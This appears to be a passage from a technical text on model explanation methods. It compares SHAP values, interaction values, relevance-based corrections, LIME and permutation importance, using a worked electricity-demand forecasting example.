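The examples below all have independent predictors, so none of the difficulties comes from correlation.

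### Separate effects and interactions

Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) writes a model as a sum of pieces, one for each group of predictors:

$$f(x)=f_\varnothing+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots n}(x).$$

The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the average forecast. The piece $f_i$ is the separate effect of predictor $i$, meaning the expected forecast when only $x_i$ is known, minus the average. To get $f_{ij}$, take the expected forecast when $x_i$ and $x_j$ are known, then subtract the average and both separate effects. Larger groups work the same way. For the demand model, in megawatts:

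| Day | Forecast | Average | Temperature | Weekday | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot weekday | 100 | 70 | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| Hot weekend day | 70 | 70 | +15 | −10 | −5 |
| Cool weekday | 60 | 70 | −15 | +10 | −5 |
| Cool weekend day | 50 | 70 | −15 | −10 | +5 |

When the predictors are independent, the pieces' variances add up to the variance of the forecast, which gives the method its name. Here the variances of the pieces are 225, 100 and 25, for a total of 350, so the interaction accounts for 7 percent of the variance.

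Each piece averages to zero over any one of its predictors. If a predictor is absent, every piece that involves it therefore drops out of the expected forecast, and a coalition's value is the sum of the pieces whose predictors are all present. These pieces are the simple games from the proof of Shapley's theorem, in which the members of a group share a fixed amount equally. Writing $G$ for a group of predictors, this gives

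$$\phi_i=\sum_{G\ni i}\frac{f_G(x_G)}{|G|}.$$

A predictor's SHAP value is its separate effect, plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. With 20 predictors, SHAP condenses up to 1,048,575 separate effects and interactions into 20 numbers. An interaction can also offset a separate effect. On the hot weekend day, it lowers temperature's SHAP value from 15 to 12.5, and a larger interaction could make that value zero or negative.

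### What interaction values restore

Lundberg and colleagues' 2018 paper on tree ensembles also introduced SHAP interaction values, which report pairs of predictors separately. For predictors $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ containing neither, the calculation starts from the amount that the two add jointly, beyond what each adds alone:

$$\delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

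A weighted average over coalitions gives the interaction value, and whatever remains of the SHAP value goes to the predictor itself:

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S),\qquad \Phi_{ii}=\phi_i-\sum_{j\neq i}\Phi_{ij}.$$

The 2 in the denominator splits the interaction equally between $\Phi_{ij}$ and $\Phi_{ji}$. On the hot weekday, $\delta_{TW}=30-15-10=5$, so each of these is 2.5. That leaves 15 for temperature and 10 for weekday, as in the first row of the table. The interaction values distinguish the demand model from $40+35T+25W$, whose interaction value is 0.

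The separation is exact as long as no more than two predictors interact at a time. In the earlier example, where 6 megawatts appear only on hot, humid weekdays, all three predictors interact and each has a SHAP value of 2. Each of the three pairs gets a total interaction value of 3. These add up to 9, so each predictor is assigned a separate effect of −1 to bring the sum back to 6. None of the predictors has a separate effect in the model, and the −1 only compensates for counting the three-way interaction too often. A full list of interaction values is also long, since 20 predictors form 190 pairs.

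*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that use groups of features to explain their own predictions, proves that one number per feature cannot represent even some very simple functions with a single group of linked features, while scores for whole groups can. In the 6-megawatt game, for example, shares of 2 each suggest that any two predictors would produce 4 megawatts, but two predictors without the third produce nothing.

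### Equal shares in a product

In a model that multiplies its predictors, the output can come entirely from their interaction. Kumar and colleagues examine $f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$, where the predictors are independent and each has a mean of 0. If any predictor is absent, the expected output is 0 because it includes that predictor's mean as a factor. Only the full coalition can have a nonzero value, so each predictor gets $f(x)/d$.

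With two predictors at 10 and 0.5, the output is 5 and each predictor gets a share of 2.5. Yet raising the first by 0.1 adds only 0.05 to the output, while raising the second by 0.1 adds 1. Predictors at 1 and 5 would get the same shares, although their effects are different. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values don't show which change would move such a model's prediction most.

Splitting the credit equally is still reasonable, because setting either predictor to its average of 0 removes the whole output. The equal split depends on both averages being 0. If the first predictor averages 4 and the second averages 1, inputs of 10 and 1.5 give an output of 15, compared with an average output of 4. The separate effects are then 6 and 2, and the interaction is 3. Each SHAP value includes half the interaction, so the values are 7.5 and 3.5.

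### A positive attribution at the top of a curve

SHAP values can mislead even when a model has only one predictor and therefore no interactions. Kumar and colleagues use the example $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is $2-\mathbb{E}[(X-1)^2]=2-2=0$. At $x=1$ the prediction is 2, and the only predictor receives the full difference from the average, so its SHAP value is also 2.

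Suppose the prediction is somebody's score, and this person wants a higher one. The attribution is positive and the person's $x$ is above average, so raising $x$ further might look like a good idea. But the curve peaks at $x=1$, and any change in either direction lowers the score. Other inputs to the same model show how little the attribution reveals about the slope:

| $x$ | Prediction | SHAP value | Slope |
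|---|---|---|---|
| −0.41 | 0 | 0 | +2.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The SHAP value is zero where the function is steepest and largest where the slope is zero. Inputs 0 and 2 have the same SHAP value but opposite slopes.

SHAP values instead explain why the model predicted $f(x)$ rather than its average prediction, as Kumar and colleagues put it. They point out that this average may be an odd baseline, because the model may not predict it for any input. In the earlier example with temperature and humidity, the average forecast was 73 megawatts, but the model only forecasts 50, 60, 70 or 100.

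Even with a better comparison, SHAP values don't show how the forecast would change if one input changed. Suppose the model forecasts 50 megawatts more demand for the hot weekday than for a cool weekend day, and SHAP attributes 30 of those megawatts to temperature. The weekday forecast would fall by 40 megawatts if that day were cool, while the weekend forecast would rise by 20 if that day were hot. Temperature's SHAP value is the average of these two effects, so it doesn't equal the effect of changing the temperature on either day.

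Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Why attributions cannot reveal the slope

The quadratic model and its mirror image, $2-(x+1)^2$, both predict 1 at $x=0$ and both have an average prediction of 0, so the SHAP value is 1 in each case. But at that point the first model's prediction rises with $x$ and the second's falls, so the SHAP value alone doesn't show whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the prediction.

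The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, generalizes this. It treats reading an attribution as a test that has to tell two kinds of model behaviour apart, such as whether the prediction rises or falls when temperature goes up slightly. Sensitivity is the probability that the test reports a rise when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports no rise when there is none. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. The theorem states that

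$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Random guessing already achieves this. For example, someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rising" at random 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

Bilodeau and colleagues call the theorem's two conditions on attribution methods, described earlier, "complete" (the attributions have the right sum) and "linear" (without interactions, each predictor's attribution depends only on its own part of the model). The second is weaker than the linearity axiom. For a model of the form $g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n)$, the two conditions together force

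$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)].$$

The model must also be flexible enough to bend near the input and compensate for that bend in a region where the background data have some weight. Neural networks can do this, and a large tree ensemble can do much the same with steps when the question is about a change of, say, one degree.

Two models without interactions can differ only in their function of temperature and still give every predictor the same attribution. This happens when the two functions have the same average and the same value at today's temperature, even if one is rising there and the other is falling. Adjusting one function far from today's temperature can make the averages match. A test based on the attributions therefore returns "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$.

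The same reasoning applies to other questions people use attributions to answer, such as whether a model responds to a suspicious predictor at all near the current input, or which way a person should change an input to get a better outcome.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because they cannot change slope in one place and compensate elsewhere to keep the same average prediction. In a linear model with independent predictors, dividing a SHAP value by the predictor's distance from its mean gives the coefficient, unless that distance is zero. The theorem also does not apply to gradients, which measure the slope directly and do not have to add up to a set total. But gradients are reliable only for very small changes, because a flexible model's slope can reverse just beyond the point where it was measured. Running the model repeatedly on nearby inputs shows how the prediction responds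 to changes of whatever size matters.

Comparing SHAP values across nearby inputs also gives more information than a single explanation. In a model without interactions, when only one predictor changes, the change in its SHAP value equals the change in the forecast, so a plot of temperature's SHAP values against temperature traces the effect correctly. With interactions, part of the effect appears in other predictors' SHAP values. When the hot weekday turns cool, the forecast falls by 40 megawatts, but temperature's SHAP value falls by only 35, from 17.5 to −17.5. The other 5 megawatts are subtracted from weekday's SHAP value, which falls from 12.5 to 7.5 although the day is still a weekday.

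### Which predictors a prediction depends on

SHAP values also don't show whether a predictor was necessary or sufficient for a prediction. Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, the temperature was necessary for its longer wings, but neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues consider this fundamentally at odds with dividing the outcome among the temperature and the two mutations.

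If a coalition is worth 1 when it guarantees long wings and 0 otherwise, temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each mutation has 1/6. But a reader can't tell from the 2/3 that the wings would have stayed short without the right temperature.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) base a more radical objection on sufficiency. They call a set of predictors sufficient if keeping those predictors at their current values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A predictor is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Equivalently, a relevant predictor belongs to at least one minimal set of predictors whose values could be changed to alter the prediction.

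In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) illustrate this with a decision tree that has four yes-or-no predictors, all equal to 0. The tree outputs 0, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of predictors 2, 3 and 4. Changing any one of these flips the output, but changing predictor 1 alone does not. Predictor 1 is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, though it can matter to other predictions.

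SHAP values can be nonzero for predictors that are irrelevant to a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if the first predictor is 1 and at least one of the other two is as well. A peak demand alert would follow this rule if it went out on hot days that are also humid or weekdays. On a cool, dry weekday, the cool weather alone guarantees that there is no alert, so humidity and weekday are irrelevant. Yet if each predictor equals 1 half the time, their SHAP values are −0.042 and +0.083, compared with −0.417 for temperature.

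This case is a weak objection to SHAP, because temperature gets by far the largest value and weekday gets a positive value because alerts are more common on weekdays. Huang and Marques-Silva found worse cases by searching small Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. In some of these functions, a relevant predictor gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. They then proved that functions with such problems exist for any number of predictors above two or three.

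### A forecast that one predictor settles

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, found the same reversal in a regression tree with two predictors. With its outputs rescaled to megawatts, their tree could forecast the load of a large factory that lets the grid operator control its demand. The forecast is 100 megawatts whenever the control is on, whatever the weather. When the control is off, the forecast is 120 megawatts on a hot day and 40 on a cool one. The control is on half the time, and half of all days are hot.

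The average forecast is 90. On a hot day with the control on, the forecast is 100, so there are 10 megawatts to divide:

| What is known | Expected forecast | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 |
| Control is on | 100 | 10 |
| Day is hot | 110 | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 10 |

The control adds 10 megawatts if it joins first and takes away 10 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0. Heat adds 20 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 10. Yet when the control is on, it fixes the forecast at 100 megawatts, whatever the temperature.

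In a functional ANOVA decomposition, the control has a separate effect of +10, heat has a separate effect of +20, and their interaction is −20. SHAP assigns half of the interaction to each predictor, so the control's +10 and its −10 share cancel to zero. SHAP interaction values would show all three numbers. A chart of ordinary SHAP values would leave the control out or put it last, and a grid operator might conclude that switching it off would make no difference, when the forecast would rise to 120.

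### Does SHAP get importance wrong?

One reply is that relevance and SHAP measure different things. SHAP averages over what one might or might not know, while relevance concerns guarantees for this particular prediction. When the state of the control is unknown, knowing that the day is hot does raise the expected forecast by 20 megawatts. Huang and Marques-Silva mention a similar objection to earlier criticisms of this kind, that some explanation methods aim to rank predictors rather than select the relevant ones.

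Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP values misleading unless they are zero for all irrelevant predictors and only those. The counterexamples prove that SHAP values can be misleading in this sense, but they don't show that relevance is what a forecaster should care about. Relevance ignores how likely other predictor values are, so a single extremely rare combination of values can make a predictor relevant.

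The counterexamples still matter to anyone who treats a SHAP value of zero as proof that a predictor had no influence. Huang and Marques-Silva describe this reading as standard, and the factory example shows that it is wrong even when the SHAP values are exact and the predictors are independent.

Another reply was that the early cases were all Boolean classifiers, which have little in common with forecasting models. Later work has largely answered this. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends sufficiency to regression by testing whether the output stays similar instead of whether the class stays the same. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give examples with real-valued inputs and outputs, including a family of continuous models whose output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In these models,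 fixing the first predictor at its current value fixes the output, yet that predictor's SHAP value is 0. The second predictor is irrelevant, but its SHAP value equals an adjustable constant in the model's formula and can be arbitrarily large.

These models are still built to produce the reversal, with every input value equally likely. They prove that it can happen in regression, but they don't show how often it happens in forecasting models trained on real data.

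### The proposed correction

Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. In their corrected game, a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, much as a coalition in the parliament example was worth 1 if it could pass a law. In the factory example, the control now scores 1 and heat scores 0. Corrected scores are never negative, and a predictor scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

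For a forecast, somebody has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. If they must be identical, almost every predictor that a smooth model uses becomes relevant, because changing it moves the forecast at least a little. With a tolerance, the scores depend on the tolerance. For the hot weekday in the original demand model, they come out as follows:

| Tolerance (megawatts) | Minimal sufficient sets | Temperature's score | Weekday's score |
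|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 | Temperature and weekday together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 30 to just under 40 | Temperature alone | 1 | 0 |
| 40 to just under 50 | Temperature alone, or weekday alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 50 or more | The empty set | 0 | 0 |

Corrected scores also discard the size of the differences. With a tolerance of 10 megawatts, a predictor that could move the forecast by 11 megawatts gets the same score as one that could move it by 500, if each is sufficient together with the same other predictors. Létoffé and colleagues consider it a strength that the scores ignore the actual output values, since the scores then also work for classes that have no numerical order, but it is a serious drawback for a forecaster who wants to know how many megawatts each predictor contributed.

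The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some kinds of Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast as the circuits grow. Their program, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a finite set of inputs, which may be the training data.

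With continuous predictors, such a check can fail the way exact matching did for conditional SHAP. If today's temperature occurs nowhere else in the data, no other observation can show that temperature alone is insufficient. If every predictor's value today is unique, they all look sufficient and get the same score.

A variant that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 if the prediction stays similar and 0 if it does not. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples. With ordinary SHAP, an irrelevant predictor outranked a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and with the variant this never happened. However, the variant isn't guaranteed to prevent the problem, because the modified model is a Boolean classifier, the kind of model in which Huang and Marques-Silva first found it.

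SHAP and nuSHAP often rank predictors very differently on models trained on standard datasets. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five predictors from each method using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. The average score was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for a logistic regression on census data, and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. All the models were classifiers, and the scores measure how far the two definitions of importance diverge, not which ranking is more useful.

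## SHAP compared with LIME

Like SHAP, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gives each predictor one number, which is its coefficient in a simple model that approximates the complex one near the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP appeared.

### From altered inputs to a few coefficients

LIME only needs to be able to run the model. To explain a forecast, it

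1. makes several thousand altered copies of the input,
2. runs the model on each copy,
3. gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, and
4. fits a linear model with only a few predictors to the weighted results.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. To keep the explanation short, they select a fixed number of predictors with a Lasso regression, then estimate coefficients for only those predictors by ordinary least squares.

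In its original examples, LIME alters a text by deleting words and an image by greying out patches, so a binary vector can describe each altered copy by recording which words or patches remain. Lundberg and Lee analysed this binary version of LIME, whose linear model has the same form as a SHAP explanation. KernelSHAP also fits a linear regression to the altered copies, but it weights them with the Shapley kernel and does not require a sparse explanation.

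### The hot weekday as a regression

Suppose LIME fits a linear model to the four expected forecasts for the hot weekday. It gives a weight of 1 to the case with both predictors known, 0.5 to each case with one and 0.25 to the case with none. Without a limit on the number of predictors, the best linear fit is

$$g(z)=67.78+18.33\,z_T+13.33\,z_W .$$

| What is known | Expected forecast | LIME fit | SHAP explanation |
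|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 67.78 | 70 |
| Temperature | 85 | 86.11 | 87.5 |
| Weekday | 80 | 81.11 | 82.5 |
| Both | 100 | 99.44 | 100 |

SHAP gives equal weight to the 15 megawatts that temperature adds alone and the 20 it adds when the weekday is known, so it attributes 17.5 megawatts to temperature. LIME gives more weight to cases close to the full input, so the 20 counts twice as much as the 15 and the result is 18.33 megawatts.

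The LIME fit loses local accuracy because it gives 99.44 instead of 100. Its intercept also differs from the base value of 70. Lundberg and Lee warn that LIME's choice of weights can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. This fit is still consistent because each coefficient is a weighted average of what the predictor adds, and the weights do not depend on the model.

Sparsity can break consistency, though. If LIME is limited to one predictor here, it keeps temperature and gives weekday an attribution of zero. If temperature mattered much less in the model, LIME would keep weekday instead. Weekday's attribution can therefore drop to zero just because temperature has become more important.

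A forecaster who only wants to know which predictor matters more can ignore a gap of 0.56 megawatts. The gap is a problem for someone who has to account for the whole difference between today's forecast and the average, because LIME's coefficients add up to 31.67 megawatts and that difference is only 30. A large gap is still a useful sign that a linear model describes the forecast poorly, and SHAP doesn't provide this sign because its values always add up to the difference.

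### What "off" means for a temperature

Forecasting models take numbers such as temperatures, which have no natural off position. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's standard software handles them. It divides each predictor's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. For each of 5,000 copies, it picks a bin at random for every predictor and draws a value from that bin. A predictor's switch is on if the drawn value falls in the same bin as the predictor's value in the input being explained.

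"Off" therefore means a value from another bin, whereas in the on/off calculation above it meant the value was unknown. For a yes-or-no predictor, it means the opposite value. With temperature off, the hot weekday becomes a cool weekday, and the four forecasts are 50, 70, 60 and 100. The same weights now give 33.33 megawatts for temperature and 23.33 for weekday. These are close to 30 and 20, the baseline SHAP values for a comparison with a cool weekend day, and far from 17.5 and 12.5.

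Tabular LIME samples each predictor independently, so it loses even the correlations that marginal SHAP preserves. Like marginal SHAP, it can run the model on off-distribution inputs.

The bins also make the explanation coarse. Two inputs that share a bin on every predictor get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their forecasts differ. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficient that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows:

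$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}}).$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the model's own coefficient, $m_{\text{in}}$ is the average sampled value in the input's bin, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the mean of the averages in the other bins. Suppose demand rises by 3 megawatts per degree and temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 40 °C. The formula then gives these attributions for temperature, in megawatts:

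| Temperature | LIME with four bins | LIME with five bins | Marginal SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C | −20 | 0 | −3 |
| 21 °C | +20 | 0 | +3 |
| 29 °C | +20 | +30 | +27 |

With four bins, a boundary lies at 20 °C, so a rise from 19 to 21 °C changes the attribution by 40 megawatts but the forecast by only 6. With five bins, both values fall in the middle bin and temperature disappears from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in an experiment with ten predictors, where changing from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

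Their analysis also shows that LIME has two desirable properties. It gives predictors that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. If the model is additive, LIME's coefficient for a predictor depends only on that predictor's own part of the model.

### How wide the neighbourhood is

LIME's default kernel width for $d$ predictors is $\sqrt{0.75d}$, according to Garreau and von Luxburg. A copy that lands in a different bin on every predictor still has a weight of $e^{-2/3}\approx0.51$, about half that of a copy that matches on all of them. The default explanation is therefore much less local than LIME's full name, "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", suggests.

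Narrowing the kernel does not fix this while the bins are in use. As the width shrinks towards zero, only copies with every switch on still count. The switches never change among those copies, so the regression cannot estimate their effects, and all the coefficients go to zero. At intermediate widths, the sign of a coefficient can depend on the width, as Garreau and von Luxburg found for a nonlinear model trained on wine data.

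*Explaining the Explainer* (2020), by the same two researchers, studies a variant of LIME that weights copies by their actual distance from the input. The model was $10x_1-10x_2$, and eight other predictors had no effect. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two active predictors attributions of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model responds equally strongly to both. At a width of 0.53, the second attribution fell to zero.

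Without bins, a narrow kernel gives LIME an advantage over SHAP, because the coefficient then approximates the slope of the model at the input. On the earlier curve $2-(x-1)^2$, the inputs 0 and 2 have the same SHAP value but opposite slopes. LIME can tell the two apart if the neighbourhood is small enough. With many samples drawn from the data's distribution, its coefficient at $x=2$ depends on the width as follows:

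| Kernel width | LIME coefficient at $x=2$ (true slope −2) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.96 |
| 0.87 (default for one predictor) | −0.29 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1.6 |

LIME draws its copies around the average of the training data, not around the input. A wide kernel therefore gives weight to many copies on the other side of the peak, where the curve rises. A narrow kernel excludes them but leaves few copies with any weight, which makes the estimate noisier. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not rule out reading LIME's coefficients as slopes, because the coefficients do not have to add up to the forecast minus the average. The user still has to find a suitable kernel width.

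### Different answers from the same input

Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples. Instability between runs has since become the most frequent criticism of the method, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Each run draws new random samples, so it fits the linear model to different data. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but does not remove the sampling error.

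Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs for a random forest that predicts from 12 predictors whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the same 120 predictions with KernelSHAP and with LIME without bins, using several seeds. The median rank correlation of the predictors between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The share attributed to age typically moved about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP, although the top three predictors usually stayed the same.

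In this comparison, KernelSHAP used 60,000 model evaluations (1,500 coalitions with 40 background observations each), while LIME used 5,000. Some of LIME's extra noise may come from this difference. More evaluations would not improve the linear approximation itself, which had a median $R^2$ of only 0.545 in the weighted neighbourhood.

Patel also rounded everyone's age to a few values before passing it to the unchanged model. In all six versions of the test, this changed age's share 3 to 14 times as much with SHAP as with LIME. One possible reason is local accuracy, which requires SHAP to distribute any change in the prediction among the predictors, while LIME's intercept can absorb it.

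LIME may be less stable for models with long input histories. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested explanations of predictions made from sequences of events. LIME's stability fell as the sequences got longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a tree ensemble. SHAP was more consistent across the two kinds of model.

### When explanation methods disagree

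Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements. Of the 25, 24 thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared and looked instead at whether the methods picked the same top predictors, in the same order and with the same signs.

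Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on models that classified criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. They used enough samples for the explanations to converge, so random noise cannot explain most of the disagreement between the methods.

Agreement between methods varied widely with the data. On images divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and shared 95 percent of their top patches. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. For a neural network that classified defendants from seven predictors, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases.

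Another 25 people, from universities and companies, then looked at pairs of explanations for this network. In 68 percent of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When KernelSHAP was one of two disagreeing explanations, they chose it 67 percent of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, a better match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons shows that an explanation is right about the model.

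SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are correct, because they measure different things. In a linear model where demand rises with temperature, temperature has a negative SHAP value on a colder than average day because it lowers the forecast relative to the average. LIME without bins gives temperature a positive coefficient on the same day because the forecast rises with temperature. The two methods therefore disagree by the sign measure, and more sampling would not change that.

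All the models in that study were classifiers. There is less evidence on forecasting models, but there the two methods seem to agree more. *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP* (2025) explained forecasts of monthly airline passenger numbers, and the value from twelve months earlier dominated the explanations. Valensky and Mohaghegh, in *Evaluating Transparency*, applied both methods to three models of the S&P 500 share index, trained on daily data going back to 1982. For a convolutional neural network, SHAP and LIME both attributed the forecasts to prices from two and three days earlier and gave no weight to the latest day. For a recurrent network and a decision tree, both gave the most weight to the latest day.

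This is weak evidence that the methods agree in general. A strong yearly cycle is easy for any method to find, and Valensky and Mohaghegh compared SHAP's overall results with LIME's explanations of individual predictions without calculating how closely the two agreed. Time series also make LIME's neighbourhood harder to define. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) raises the question of whether a "local" observation is one from an adjacent date or one with a similar recent history. The two definitions can select different periods and so produce different coefficients for the same forecast.

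## SHAP compared with permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much less accurate a model becomes when someone shuffles the values of one predictor. This requires data on actual demand, which SHAP and LIME don't need because they explain the model's forecasts. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees trained on random parts of the data, but it works for any model.

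### Shuffling one predictor

To find the permutation importance of temperature, a forecaster

1. runs the trained model on data with known outcomes and records the average error,
2. shuffles the temperature column, so that each day gets the temperature of a random day, and leaves the other columns alone,
3. runs the same model on the altered data, and
4. subtracts the first error from the second.

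Shuffling keeps the same temperatures in the data but breaks their connection with the outcome and with the other predictors.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned this recipe into a definition that does not depend on one random shuffle. Write $L$ for the loss, such as squared error, $X_{-j}$ for all predictors except $j$, and $X_j'$ for the value of predictor $j$ in an independent observation. Then

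$$e_{\text{orig}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X))\big],\qquad e_{\text{switch}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f(X_j',X_{-j}))\big].$$

The difference $e_{\text{switch}}-e_{\text{orig}}$ is the permutation importance. Fisher and colleagues mostly use the ratio $e_{\text{switch}}/e_{\text{orig}}$, which they call model reliance. A ratio of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged, and 2 means it doubles the error. To estimate $e_{\text{switch}}$, they average over all pairs of different observations or, if that takes too long, swap values between two halves of the data.

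Suppose the only errors in the earlier demand model, $50+10W+20T+20TW$, are random noise. Shuffling $T$ changes its value on half of all days. The forecast then moves by 40 megawatts on weekdays and 20 at weekends, so the mean squared error rises by $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(40^2+20^2)=500$ squared megawatts. Shuffling the weekday variable, $W$, raises it by 250.

### The mean absolute SHAP value

The usual global SHAP score, as in the load forecasting example, is a predictor's average absolute SHAP value over $N$ forecasts:

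$$I_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|.$$

The outcome $Y$ does not appear in this formula, so the score cannot show whether a predictor makes the forecasts better.

In the demand model, temperature's SHAP values are ±17.5 megawatts on weekdays and ±12.5 at weekends, so its score is 15. The weekday variable has values of ±12.5 on hot days and ±7.5 on cool ones, so its score is 10. Removing the interaction while keeping the separate effects would leave both scores unchanged, because the interaction makes SHAP values larger on some days and smaller on others, and here the changes cancel in the average.

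The interaction raises the permutation importance scores from 450 and 200 to 500 and 250. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of course slides from Munich, notes that shuffling a predictor destroys every interaction it takes part in. The whole interaction therefore counts towards both scores, and their sum is not meaningful.

### A predictor that moves forecasts without improving them

Suppose a model includes a column of standard normal random numbers. In a small training set, these numbers correlate with demand by chance, so least squares gives them a coefficient of 50 megawatts.

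| Measure | On the training data | On new data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value (megawatts) | 40 | 40 |
| Permutation importance (squared megawatts) | 5,000 | 0 |

The SHAP score is 50 times the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is about 0.80. The 5,000 is twice the squared coefficient times the predictor's variance, a formula for linear models from Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features*. On new data, the original random numbers are no more useful than shuffled ones, so shuffling changes nothing on average.

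Computing SHAP values on new data does not solve the problem, because the model's forecasts still depend on the column of random numbers. The column's permutation importance of 0 suggests that it is harmless, but deleting its term from the model would lower the error on new data by 2,500 squared megawatts.

Flexible models can also make irrelevant predictors look important on the training data. *Feature Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a support vector machine trained on 200 observations of 50 random predictors. Many of the predictors looked important on the training data, but almost none did on unseen data. Measuring importance on held-out data is safer for a flexible model, although Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can also give reliable estimates if the models are simple enough for the sample size.

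*Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) simulated data with six predictors, three of them unrelated to the outcome. With XGBoost, a tree ensemble, all three unrelated predictors had SHAP scores clearly above zero. With noisier data, the scores no longer separated them from two predictors that did matter. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* reports that SHAP also inflates the importance of irrelevant predictors with many distinct values, though less than the standard impurity measure for random forests.

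### Three numbers for the same predictor

Different measures can give a model's features very different importance scores, even when the model has not overfit. Suppose $Y=X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where both predictors are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of them. The model has learned the correct formula, $f(x)=x_1+x_2$.

Shuffling the first predictor replaces $X_1$ with $X_1'$, so the model's error becomes $X_1-X_1'+\varepsilon$. Because $X_1$ and $X_1'$ are independent and each has variance 1, the mean squared error rises by 2.0.

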